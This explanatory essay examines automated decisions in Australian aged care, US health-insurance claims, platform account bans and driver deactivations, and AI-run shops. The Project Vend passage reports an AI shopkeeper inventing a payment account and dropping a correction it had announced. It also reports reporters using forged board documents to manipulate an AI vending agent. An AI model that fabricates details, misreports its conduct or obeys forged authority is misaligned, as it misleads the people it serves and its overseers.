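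A formula that is applied consistently can still be wrong. If it underestimates a particular kind of illness, it will do so for everyone who has it, in every state. People also need to see a rule to know whether it treats them equally, and the official who described the regression equations noted that the Aged Care Rules set out only the first two layers, not the equations. Rae's description of the automated step as applying the rules therefore seems incomplete, at least for the rules as they stood at launch.

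The same official wrote that the algorithm was "not a black box model" and that independent experts could examine it. A year later the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box", according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). Both descriptions can be true, because officials can read the formula but the people it affects cannot see it. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October 2026. The Ombudsman welcomed this but could not yet tell whether it gave outside experts enough to work out a person's level themselves.

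### What the trials tested

The department often cites the 2023 trial, which collected 22,002 assessments, but far fewer of these included tests for some of the conditions that complicate care. According to Taylor Fry's review, which is among the department's papers, fewer than 3% of participants, or at most about 660 people, completed each of the two incontinence scales and the depression scale. This was not necessarily a fault in the trial, since most participants probably didn't meet the criteria for taking those tests, but it left less evidence about people with those problems. Assessors also rarely used the memory and cognition tests until the department reminded them partway through.

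Taylor Fry mainly judged whether the data were fit for building a classification system to run alongside human funding assessments in 2024–25. It thought it would be prudent to run such a system for a while without affecting anyone's funding. Its brief did not cover whether the system would work well enough to remove the human decision-maker, and Taylor Fry urged the department not to rely on its opinion alone.

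In its response to the Ombudsman, the department also cited more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that it had used to adjust the algorithm. Support at Home didn't exist yet, so those assessments can't have set anyone's funding under it. In that respect, they resembled the trial run Taylor Fry had in mind. The Ombudsman replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

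This may explain why the Aged Care Guide could report, from a Senate estimates hearing, that nobody had trialled the algorithm before its rollout. The department had tested the questions and used the answers to build the formula, but that is different from testing the finished formula with real control over funding. The most useful test of that kind would have compared the formula's level with the level an experienced assessor would have chosen for the same person.

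Aged Care Insite also criticises the tool's accuracy, arguing that each of the eleven tests has its own error rate and that the errors compound when the tool combines the results. Whether they compound depends on how the tool combines them. If a correct level required eleven correct results and each test was independently right 95% of the time, only 57% of people would get the correct level (0.95 to the power of 11). But assessors don't use every test on every person, and some errors cancel out in a weighted sum.

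Aged Care Insite says that no studies show how accurately integrated assessments predict the services people use or their outcomes. It also suggests that the algorithm may systematically give less funding than experts would. The Ombudsman's investigation could not settle this because it did not test whether the results were clinically correct or establish how often they were wrong. Staff can't correct a wrong result, which would be a problem even if the formula were fairly accurate.

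### Getting a wrong level changed

A woman can end up with too little funding in two ways. The assessor might record that she can shower alone when she can't. Or the assessment might be correct, but the formula might still produce a level that no clinician would choose for her.

The system has always had a remedy for the first kind of mistake. A delegate who finds an error can request a correction within 42 days of the decision. In June 2026 the government made this easier by letting staff reopen and edit assessments. HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) criticised the change as insufficient. Editing an assessment helps only if one of the answers was wrong, because entering the same answers again will produce the same level.

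For the second kind of mistake, the woman or her registered supporter has 28 days from receiving the decision to ask the department in writing to review the classification. The department's papers call classification decisions reviewable but do not explain whether a reviewer may choose a level that the algorithm did not produce. In Australian law, someone who reviews the merits of a decision, including a tribunal, normally has the same powers as the original decision-maker and must apply the same rules. If that holds here, a reviewer could correct a wrong answer used in the formula and arrive at a new level, but could not depart from the formula even if its result was absurd.

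The Aged Care Guide reports 989 requests for review, compared with 170 in 2024–25. Of the 606 cases finalised, reviewers affirmed 92 decisions and varied or set aside 132, so they changed 59% of those 224 decisions. Applicants withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. These figures do not show whether reviewers were correcting the answers or the formula's treatment of them.

Rae was reassured that only about 0.5% of assessments go to review. At that rate, the more than 130,000 assessments in the March quarter of 2026 would lead to roughly 650 requests. The low rate isn't good evidence that the other 99.5% of results were right, because applicants are old and often ill, they have four weeks to write in, and until October 2026 they couldn't see how the algorithm worked. The 59% doesn't necessarily apply to everyone either, since people with a good case are more likely to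 ask for a review. More than a third of the finalised requests were withdrawn, and some of those applicants may have given up.

A petition on Change.org, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, describes one result of the kind people object to. The organiser's partner has a brain tumour and relies on physiotherapy to keep walking. The partner was on level 3 of four under the old system, and after a reassessment the algorithm chose level 3 of eight, which the organiser calls "a fraction of the support". This is one family's account in a campaign document, and we can't tell from it whether the assessor left something out. But if the assessor recorded everything correctly and thought the level too low, neither the assessor nor the delegate could have raised the level.

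### How much of the waiting comes from the algorithm

Much of the public anger is about delay, and people wrongly blame the algorithm for some of it. About 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, just before the launch, and the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days, according to the ANAO. Rae said in June 2026 that the median wait was consistently under a month. These figures don't establish that waits got shorter, because a few very long waits raise the average but hardly affect the median.

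The algorithm probably had little effect on that wait, because it runs only after the interview. The wait for an interview depends mostly on how many assessors there are and how many people need assessing.

The next wait, for the funding itself, depends heavily on how many places the government pays for. In *Aged care service delivery*, an Australian Senate committee referred to more than 200,000 older people waiting for a home care package or an assessment. The committee asked the government to release all 83,000 packages it had promised and to work towards ending rationing. The petition cites a finding by Four Corners, an Australian television programme, that more than 4,800 people died in 2024–25 while waiting for care they had already been assessed as needing. Those deaths came before the November 2025 launch, while assessors still had their override.

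The priority algorithm does affect who waits longest. HelloCare reports that a 91-year-old Melbourne man died during a ten-month wait that was acceptable under the algorithm. An assessor with the power to override it might have moved him up the queue, but other people would then have waited slightly longer, and the queue would have been no shorter.

The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) lists these causes separately: flaws in the assessment tool, long waits, the structure of co-payments, rising prices and too much reliance on hardship applications. It warns that together they may be undermining the programme's aim of keeping people at home.

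### A year of outside pressure

The Senate referred Support at Home to a committee on 4 November 2025, three days after the program's launch (Parliament of Australia, *Support at Home Program*). In April 2026 the Ombudsman announced an investigation of the assessment tool. The Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026) supported the investigation and called for human oversight. Twenty-one federal politicians from several parties signed an open letter that also called for human oversight.

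Anne Ruston, the opposition's spokeswoman on health and aged care, introduced a bill in the Senate to restore the override. According to the Change.org petition, the Senate passed it and the government is blocking it in the House of Representatives.

The Ombudsman reported on 26 October that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not followed two recommendations from the royal commission on Robodebt, an earlier automated scheme that wrongly demanded money from welfare recipients. The Ombudsman recommended a law allowing delegates to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. The department only noted this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for escalating complex cases.

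A month later the Senate committee also supported an override, as Cedar News' *Report finds Support at Home co-payments should be reviewed* (2026) reports. The committee found in its interim report that flawed scoring delays care and pushes people into hospitals or residential homes too early, according to Yesil Science's *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (2026).

The government has made or promised several changes of its own.

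| Change | Date | Months after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Priority access for people with motor neurone disease announced | June 2026 | 7 |
| Staff able to reopen and edit assessments | June 2026 | 7 |
| Information about the algorithm published | October 2026 | 11 |
| Review route for exceptional circumstances | expected January 2027 | 14 |
| Independent review of both algorithms published | due in first half of 2027 | 14 to 20 |

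The change for motor neurone disease, a rare and incurable illness that can progress very quickly, shows that the rules are not hard to change. Rae said his concerns had grown over weeks before he announced an amendment to the Aged Care Rules and a three-month review of how the tool sets priorities. A central rule can help everyone with a named disease at once, which individual overrides cannot do. But people with motor neurone disease had to wait until their problem reached the minister, and the amendment does not help people with other illnesses that progress just as fast.

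Rule-change time was therefore short only when the minister wanted a change. Correction time was worse. From launch until at least January 2027, an assessor who sees that accurate answers have produced a bad level has no power to change it. The IAT already has an override function that prompts the user for a reason, but assessors can't use it because of how the department reads the law and because the government prefers it that way.

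The override ban also deprived the department of information. If trained assessors could override a level and had to explain why, the department would have a running list, sorted by condition and region, of cases in which they thought the formula had failed. A cluster of overrides for motor neurone disease might have exposed that problem within weeks. Officials did promise to monitor the algorithm's outcomes and invited feedback, but data on outcomes don't show which levels an assessor would have changed.

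The same records would help with the government's worry about consistency, because the department could compare override rates between organisations and question any that stood out, much as it already planned to do with forbidden overrides. The Ombudsman's proposed test would need tightening, however. More funding is in almost any older person's best interests, so a delegate could use the best-interests half of the test to justify nearly any increase. A reviewer could check the other half, which requires a clinically inappropriate result.

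## A test in firms: customers, workers and management

The best reason to expect automated decisions to work better in business than in government is that customers can leave. An older Australian who gets too little care funding can't apply to another government, but a shopper who is wrongly refused a refund can go to another shop next time. A shop that loses enough customers has a reason to repair its refund software, even without a Senate inquiry.

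The threat of losing customers is weak where they are locked in. In the United States, employers choose many people's health insurer. People on private Medicare plans choose their own, but Economy for Everyone's *AI and Claims & Eligibility Systems* (2026), an unsigned policy analysis, points out that they can usually leave only at set times of year. An insurer may also be glad to lose a patient whose care is expensive. Firms also make decisions about people who are not their customers. If a ride-hailing firm wrongly dismisses a driver, passengers won't notice as long as another car turns up.

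### Refusing small claims at Cigna

Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, used to pay many small claims without reviewing them. To refuse a claim on medical grounds, it needed a nurse and then a doctor to examine it, which could cost a few hundred dollars, and many of the tests being claimed for cost no more than that.

Software let the health insurer Cigna refuse claims with little work by its doctors. In March 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described the system, called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), using internal documents and interviews with former staff. It holds a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for each illness. When a claim doesn't match the list, the software flags it, and a company doctor signs the refusals in batches. The documents show that doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, which took an average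 of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours in total.

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. At the time, it paid every claim for the test without review. Officials estimated that with the change Cigna would deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 a claim. They acknowledged in their presentation that this would "create a negative customer experience", but Cigna still added the test.

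Slow human review had protected patients in this case, because carefully refusing a claim wasn't worth the money. It may also have led the insurer to pay for many useless tests. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician whose team built the system, told ProPublica that it was designed to stop unneeded or even harmful care, and that everyone gains when health care costs less. Cigna said that the system speeds up payment by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes, and the same list of codes can be used both to stop unneeded care and to speed up payment.

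Correcting a refusal took much longer. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, had a $350 blood test in the autumn of 2021 that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna refused to pay. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, although finding a deficiency requires a test. An outside reviewer overruled Cigna seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. Few people would go to that trouble over $350, and Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal.

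Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023, alleging that it had promised that doctors would decide their claims but used software to decide them, with doctors as a rubber stamp. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) admitted using PxDx to determine whether some claims were medically necessary, but denied that PxDx is an "algorithm". Cigna gives a fuller defence in the two sides' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), where it disputes the figure of 1.2 seconds and says its doctors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. That list does not mention the patient's medical records. The two sides therefore disagree about what counts as a review and how long the reviews took.

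The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California has not decided whether Cigna's use of PxDx was lawful, but its main factual finding so far favours Cigna. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the court found that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six patients. A Cigna doctor had sworn that every PxDx refusal comes with a particular kind of letter, and that Cigna had sent those three no such letter. The patients argued that Cigna often hides its use of PxDx, but they had no evidence of it. The three were apparently wrong about how Cigna had decided their claims, which is hard to tell from outside the company.

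The judge also dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits. He let the other three continue with a claim that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members, and let two of them also continue with a claim under California's unfair competition law. One of the three dropped out in August 2026, according to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). By then, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. In their *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, the two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the patients to ask for permission to sue on behalf of everyone PxDx had refused. The trial date was 30 November 2027.

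### Predicting a patient's recovery at UnitedHealth

The UnitedHealth case involves much larger sums per patient. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth built nH Predict, which estimates how long someone will need care after leaving hospital by comparing them with about six million earlier patients. Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices, recounts one patient's experience in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026). Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

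Lokken's estate and other plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used the nH Predict algorithm in place of doctors to cut off patients' care. The "90% error rate" cited online comes from their complaint and covers only refusals that someone challenged.

UnitedHealth denies that the software makes coverage decisions. *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*, published by Becker's, quotes a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, who called the software a guide for telling families and care providers what help a patient may need. The spokesperson said coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

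Both accounts could be partly true. Even an advisory forecast has authority if managers punish staff for departing from it. Potter cites internal documents, first reported by the news site STAT, that set a 2023 target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days nH Predict projected. Staff who missed the target risked discipline. On a 20-day stay, 1% is less than five hours. The target may have applied to an average across many patients, which would leave more room for individual cases but still push staff towards the forecast.

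The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Economy for Everyone reports that the refusal rate for skilled nursing facilities rose from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022. It also notes that nobody has independently established that nH Predict was the main cause. UnitedHealth could have tightened its criteria in the same years, in which case the software might have carried out a policy that managers had already chosen.

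Much of the case now depends on a promise in the insurance contract. The judge dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but kept the contract claims because UnitedHealth's plan documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The patients argue in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for a human review they didn't get. On that theory, the review is part of what members buy, even if a doctor would have reached the same decision.

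UnitedHealth wanted the court to settle first whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases, and to limit early document exchange to that question. The court refused and in March 2026 ordered the company to produce documents on how the software works, whether its designers meant it to replace doctors, how the company rewarded care coordinators and what its internal AI Review Board had done. UnitedHealth does not have to hand over the source code, data or rules. The court's choice seems sensible, because the code would show how the software makes a forecast but not whether a doctor felt free to ignore it.

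The court postponed the question of who really decides. On 1 September 2026 the magistrate judge let UnitedHealth add a defence that could block claims about prices filed with a regulator, and told both sides to propose later deadlines, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). Under the previous timetable, which Elkins (2026) set in May in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, the case would have been ready for trial in about December 2027, more than five years after Lokken's injury.

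### Losing an account

Software on a social network can also remove a person from the service. In mid-2025 many Instagram and Facebook users complained that Meta, which owns both, had wrongly closed their accounts, in some cases for supposedly breaking rules on child sexual exploitation. The BBC reported in July 2025 that more than a hundred people had contacted it. Meta acknowledged a technical error affecting some Facebook groups but told the BBC that it was not aware of a wider spike in mistaken suspensions. Outsiders could not check this, because only Meta knows how many accounts it closed and how many it restored.

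Users could appeal inside the app, but several described quick refusals that didn't address what they had written. Some paid for Meta Verified, a subscription that includes access to support staff, in the hope of reaching a person. Others went to journalists. Meta restored the accounts that the BBC raised with its press office. One was restored within hours, after its owner had tried for a month without success. Someone at Meta could therefore correct a decision quickly once the case reached them.

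Meta has good reason to suspend accounts quickly when it suspects child abuse, because waiting could expose more children to harm. It has much less reason to make a suspension permanent before anyone has properly considered the user's explanation. But Meta has more to lose from missing a real offender, which can bring prosecutions and terrible publicity, than from wrongly banning a user, which costs it a little advertising revenue. A wrongly banned user may lose years of photographs or a business's customers, and may be distressed by the accusation.

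In December 2025 Meta announced a single support hub for both services and began testing an AI assistant to help people recover accounts. Its Oversight Board, a body that Meta funds to review its content decisions, took its first case about a permanent account ban in January 2026. Users in the European Union also have stronger rights to complain. An AI assistant could help if it can read a user's explanation and reopen the case, but if it only explains the decision, it will add another step before users reach someone who can change it.

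### Dismissing drivers by software

Drivers for ride-hailing firms depend on an account for their income. Software flags drivers whose trips match patterns that the firm associates with fraud, such as false locations or repeated cancellations. The firm may then block the account while staff review the evidence, and "deactivate" the driver if they agree with the flag. Deactivation amounts to dismissal for the driver, and it often comes with a short message that names a category of misconduct but no particular trip.

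Several drivers from Britain and Portugal took Uber to court in Amsterdam, where it has its European headquarters. EU data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. Uber said that specialists at its office in Kraków, Poland, had reviewed the cases. A lower court accepted this in 2021, but the Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that part of the ruling in April 2023. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown what its reviewers did in these cases or what qualified them to do it, and that the reviewers had not heard the drivers' side. It described their part as not much more than a purely symbolic act.

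In a companion judgment on Ola, an Indian ride-hailing firm that then operated in Britain, the court considered software that scored drivers on their likelihood of fraud and made deductions from their pay. It ordered Ola to disclose more about the criteria behind such decisions. Uber also had to explain why it had deactivated drivers' accounts. In October 2023, in litigation that had begun in 2020, a Dutch court imposed penalties of €584,000 on Uber because its explanations were inadequate. An explanation can help a driver answer an accusation, but it does not restore the account or the lost earnings.

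In both the Amsterdam case and the California case against Cigna, only the firm knew what had happened inside it. Uber lost in Amsterdam because it produced too little evidence of real human judgement, while three patients lost in California because they could not rebut Cigna's evidence about which system had handled their claims. The rulings don't conflict, because the laws and the questions differed. But an outsider has a far better chance where the firm has to prove that a person reviewed the decision. The EU's newer Platform Work Directive goes further for drivers and couriers.

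Job applicants are in a weaker position than drivers because they have no account to lose and often don't know why they were rejected. Derek Mobley, an American who says employers turned him down for more than a hundred jobs, is suing Workday, whose software many of those employers used to handle applications. He alleges that it discriminated by race, age and disability. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. Workday denies discriminating and says that employers control their own hiring decisions.

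In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which applicants over 40 could ask to join. She did not decide whether the software discriminated. Workday had told the court that employers using its tools had rejected some 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. The figure does not separate automatic rejections from others, but at that scale one supplier's mistake could affect a great many applicants. An applicant treated unfairly by one employer's recruiter can try elsewhere, but when many employers use the same screening software, the applicant may face the same mistake at each of them.

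### An AI manager who can read everything

So far the firms have used software to make decisions about customers and workers, while people ran the business. Dwarkesh Patel, an American podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argued in *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025) that automating the managers as well would bring larger gains. He thinks people pay too much attention to how clever a single AI might be and too little to what many AIs could do together.

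Part of his argument is that a firm could copy an AI, with all its skills and knowledge of the firm, as often as it could pay for the computing power. The copies could try different tasks and combine what they learned. A firm can't copy an outstanding engineer or manager, and training a successor takes years and loses much of what the first one knew.

The head of a company with 200,000 employees has limited time and attention, so he relies on summaries that each layer of managers has shortened and perhaps made to sound better. Copies of an AI chief executive could read the original messages, sit in on every project and apply the same strategy to all of them. Departments would then misunderstand each other less and hide less bad news.

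Complaints can go unread because there are too many of them. An AI manager that read every one could notice within a day that a rule was going wrong, which would remove one cause of slow correction. But unread complaints were only part of the problem at Cigna, where officials predicted that patients would dislike the new refusals and introduced them anyway to save money. An AI chief executive with the same aim could read every complaint and make the same choice. Copies of one AI manager would also share its blind spots, so a firm full of them might have nobody left who would notice that a decision was bad.

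### Shops that an AI has run

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, and Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems, tried this on a very small scale in 2025. In *Project Vend*, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius ran a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was little more than a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for paying. Claudius chose the stock, found suppliers, set prices and talked to customers over the office messaging system. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work.

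The shop's net worth fell from about $1,000 to under $800. Claudius found suppliers for unusual requests and refused some improper ones, but it ignored an offer of $100 for drinks that cost about $15 and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. Customers easily talked it into discounts, and for a while it told them to send payments to an account it had made up.

A customer pointed out to Claudius that a discount for Anthropic's employees made little sense when they were nearly all of its customers. Claudius agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again. By the measures used earlier, it admitted the error almost immediately but didn't keep to the correction, whereas a human shopkeeper might have argued for longer and then remembered the new rule.

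In December 2025, Anthropic reported on a second phase, in which it had moved Claudius to newer models, given it better records of customers and costs, and made it check prices and delivery times before promising anything. Anthropic had also added an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. The chief executive seems to have contributed little, since it approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic gave more credit to the procedures and concluded that "bureaucracy matters".

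That counts against the idea that an AI firm could do without the procedures of a human one. The checklists made Claudius slower to answer but better at its job, much as a form can stop a new clerk from promising what the office can't deliver. Claudius and its manager also ran on models from the same company, so the manager was not a very independent check.

The *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in its newsroom in late 2025, and it lost more than $1,000. Reporters persuaded it to give its stock away, and it bought a PlayStation and a live fish. When the AI chief executive tried to restore order, a reporter presented forged board documents that appeared to remove the chief executive's powers, and the machine started giving things away again. In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a full shop in San Francisco, where an AI agent called Luna also hired the human staff.

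These were tiny businesses, and many of their customers were trying to trick them. AI models have also improved a lot since, so the losses are a poor guide to how a current model would perform. The forged documents matter more in deciding whether to give a system final authority, because a manager who takes instructions through text needs a reliable way to tell who is entitled to give them. Greater skill at running a shop doesn't by itself provide one.

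### Software with a seat on the board

Several organisations have announced AI board members, but the title often implies more authority than the law allows. In 2014 Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong investment firm, said it had appointed a program called VITAL to its board, though legally VITAL was at most an observer. In 2024 the Abu Dhabi conglomerate IHC gave an AI system a seat as a non-voting observer. In 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, announced that its system, SKAI, would have a vote.

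In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, every director must be a human being. British law requires at least one human director and allows a company to serve as another, but software is neither. A board in either place could ask an AI for its opinion and even promise to follow it, but only the human directors' votes would count, and they would keep the legal duties. It is unclear how a court would treat a decision that passed only because of SKAI's vote.

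A program can have real authority without a vote, and a vote gives it no control if the other members routinely outvote it. The people working with VITAL reportedly agreed not to make an investment unless the program supported it. If they kept to that, VITAL could block any deal, even though it was only an observer with no legal power.

### Who pays for a wrong decision

Delegation has made firms faster at the things they wanted to do more of. Economy for Everyone cites an industry estimate that software settles 80% to 85% of American health insurance claims without human involvement, at a cost of cents per claim instead of about $20. Most patients whose claims are approved are presumably glad of the speed, but it also allowed Cigna to refuse claims that had once been too small to be worth contesting.

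It was harder to get firms to correct a system's mistakes when someone else paid for them. Anthropic could see Claudius's losses in the shop's accounts, and it changed the system within months. When an insurer wrongly refuses a test, the patient pays the bill and the insurer's accounts show a saving. Economy for Everyone reports that the insurer CVS first expected its own software for reviewing care after hospital to save $10 million to $15 million, then raised the estimate to $77.3 million within months. Such figures don't distinguish correct refusals from wrong ones.

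Economy for Everyone concludes that whether a system helps people depends more on its aim than on its technology. Its best comparison comes from government. When American states rechecked who qualified for Medicaid in 2023 and 2024, they handled 61% of renewals by looking people up in existing databases. The states had set up the software to keep eligible people enrolled, so these people kept their cover without filling in a form.

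A firm's aim doesn't fully explain these mistakes. Uber has no obvious interest in dismissing honest drivers, who earn it money, and Meta gains nothing by banning a harmless photographer. Both firms were trying to stop real abuse and could tolerate mistakes about individuals because they had plenty of other drivers and users. Such a firm can neglect to correct its mistakes for years without meaning harm, at least until a court ruling or newspaper report makes one expensive.

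## Choosing which decisions to hand over

Software determines the outcome for both Norway's child benefit and Australia's aged care funding, but only the first can be decided from official records, which show whether a family has a young child living in Norway. Two good assessors might disagree about how much help an 85-year-old needs to stay in her own home. If the assessment is too low, she may have moved into a nursing home by the time anyone corrects it.

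An institution should therefore examine the decision before it considers the software. It should ask whether people can state the right answer in advance, whether it can undo an error, whether the decision grants or refuses something, how often unusual cases arise, whether the decision calls for a value judgement, and whether the law allows a machine to make it. The institution can't sensibly add up the answers, because one bad answer can outweigh five good ones.

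### Answers that people can state in advance

*Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026), a submission to an Australian Senate committee, compares two hypothetical benefits. The first goes to anyone listed as a citizen in a database. A clerk could look up the name, but a computer does it faster and at least as accurately. The second goes to citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty, and someone has to judge how likely that is.

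An agency could make the second benefit more like the first by defining risk of poverty as an income below $30,000. Software could apply that rule perfectly and still turn away a man who earns $31,000 and spends a third of it on medicine. Designers can replace almost any question with one that a computer can answer, so the choice to automate should depend on whether people who know the subject would accept the answers.

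Before buying software, an agency can cheaply test whether a decision is suitable for automation. It could give the same two hundred old files to several experienced officials, have them decide separately, and compare their decisions with the rule's results. If the officials agree with each other and with the rule, the decision is a good candidate. If they agree with each other but not with the rule, the rule has left something out. If they disagree among themselves, the decision depends on judgement or on facts missing from the files, and nobody could show that the software's decisions were right.

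Under section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. An authority has discretion when it can choose what to do once the facts are clear, as when it "may" revoke a licence. It has a margin of judgement when it has some freedom to interpret a vague legal standard, such as whether a candidate is suitable for a post. This rule makes it fairly easy to tell which decisions can be automated, but it also leaves officials making some routine decisions in which their discretion never changes the outcome. Tax and social security have separate rules.

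Language models make it harder to apply this test. A model can reach a sensible result in a case that no rule covers, so an agency no longer has to write down every answer first. But it still needs some way of knowing whether the results are right. However good the model is, the agency can measure its error rate only if experienced officials can review a sample of its decisions and agree about which ones were wrong.

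### Errors that the institution can't undo

Whether an error is reversible depends on how long it takes to correct as well as on the kind of decision. A shop that wrongly refuses a refund can pay it a month later with an apology, but if a benefits office pays what it owes six months late, the claimant may already have lost her flat. An agency that corrects wrong refusals within a week can therefore safely automate more decisions than one that takes a year.

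Canada's federal government uses reversibility to decide how much an automated system may do. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making sorts systems into four impact levels. The effects are reversible and brief at level I, likely to be reversible and short-term at level II, hard to reverse and continuing at level III, and irreversible and perpetual at level IV. Systems at levels I and II may decide without a person, but a human must make the final decision at levels III and IV.

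An agency works out the level by filling in a questionnaire. Most answers are yes or no or a point on a scale, and the form weights the answers and adds them up (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). *Is This Not Enough?*, the same paper, compares the assessment of Canada's visitor-visa system with applicants' accounts on Reddit. It finds that waiting and uncertainty had consequences for applicants that the assessment did not adequately capture. Reddit posts don't represent all applicants, but the gap is easy to understand, because reversing a refusal can't make up for a wedding the applicant has already missed.

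Volume also makes errors harder to undo, because software can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. Brennan and colleagues cite an Australian audit of the system that calculates fortnightly pensions. The auditors estimated that between July 2021 and June 2024 the system underpaid pensioners by $1.33 billion and overpaid them by $3.67 billion. The agency can send underpaid pensioners the money they are owed, but to undo the overpayments it would have to ask pensioners to return money they had probably already spent.

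### Granting and refusing

Canada's visitor-visa triage deals with the risk of wrong refusals by not letting the software refuse anyone. If the software classes an application as routine, it automatically finds the applicant eligible. An officer then checks for other reasons to keep the person out, such as a criminal record, and makes the final decision on the visa. All other applications go to an officer, who decides eligibility too.

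The main argument for letting software grant requests but not refuse them is that institutions are better able than applicants to deal with mistakes. An institution that wrongly grants a visa or a payment has staff and lawyers to handle the error. A person who is wrongly refused may be ill, abroad or short of money, and has to start the correction herself.

Automatic approvals can also give officials more time for the harder applications, provided managers don't cut staff. Suppose an office has 200 hours for 1,000 applications, or 12 minutes each. If software approves 600 of them, the office can spend 30 minutes on each of the other 400.

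However, where money or places are limited, as in aged care, a grant to one person leaves less for others. A wrong grant can also harm the recipient later, as with the overpaid pensions. And an officer may read the remaining files with suspicion because the computer did not clear them.

Leaving refusals to people doesn't guarantee that anyone considers them carefully. Since 2018 Canadian visa officers have used a separate tool, Chinook, that condenses long files into summaries. According to Das and colleagues, immigration lawyers complained that some officers relied on the summaries and sent standard refusals that seemed unconnected to the evidence. Canada's immigration department replies that Chinook is just a tool based on Microsoft Excel and makes no decisions.

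### Unusual cases

Unusual cases can affect many people even if they are a small share of the total. Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for disabled people's support, processes about 660,000 claims a day. If its software mishandled one claim in a thousand because of a fact its designers hadn't expected, it would mishandle about 660 a day.

An agency can estimate the rate of unusual cases before launch by checking how often, and why, officials departed from the ordinary result in the past. This estimate will probably be too low, because officials sometimes fix a problem over the phone without recording it. Unusual cases also tend to be concentrated in certain groups, so an average of one in a thousand could hide a rate of one in twenty among people without a fixed address.

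Letting unusual cases leave the automatic process before the decision matters at least as much. German tax law lets the tax office issue an assessment entirely by computer unless there is a reason for an official to look at the return. Taxpayers can create such a reason by writing in a free-text box on the form. With such a box, the woman whose employer paid her twice in one month could have explained the early payday, and an official would have read her explanation before deciding.

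If half of all applicants write in the box, the agency will save less than it hoped, but it will also learn that the cases were less ordinary than it thought. It can find this out in a trial, while it still pays staff to decide every case.

### Value judgements

Some decisions remain hard even when every fact is known, because reasonable people want different things. Australia's new disability insurance law has become a test of how far an agency can automate such decisions. Critics correctly said that it would let computers exercise discretion, but they left out an important limit.

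The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains how the head of the agency that runs the NDIS may arrange for a program to exercise a discretion, make an evaluative judgement or form a state of mind, such as being satisfied that a claim meets the requirements. The agency head must first issue an instrument that lists particular circumstances and the result that must always follow from each. The circumstances must be objective enough for a computer to detect, and a case that fits none of them goes to a person.

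The memorandum gives the example of a request for a cheap piece of equipment. The program can approve the request if the item costs less than a set threshold, is on an approved list and fits the person's existing plan. The head of the agency has in effect exercised the discretion once, in advance, for all such requests. Software designers do much the same in a system-level bureaucracy, except that here someone has to sign the rules and publish them. An amendment in July requires the rules to be published at least seven days before they take effect, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026).

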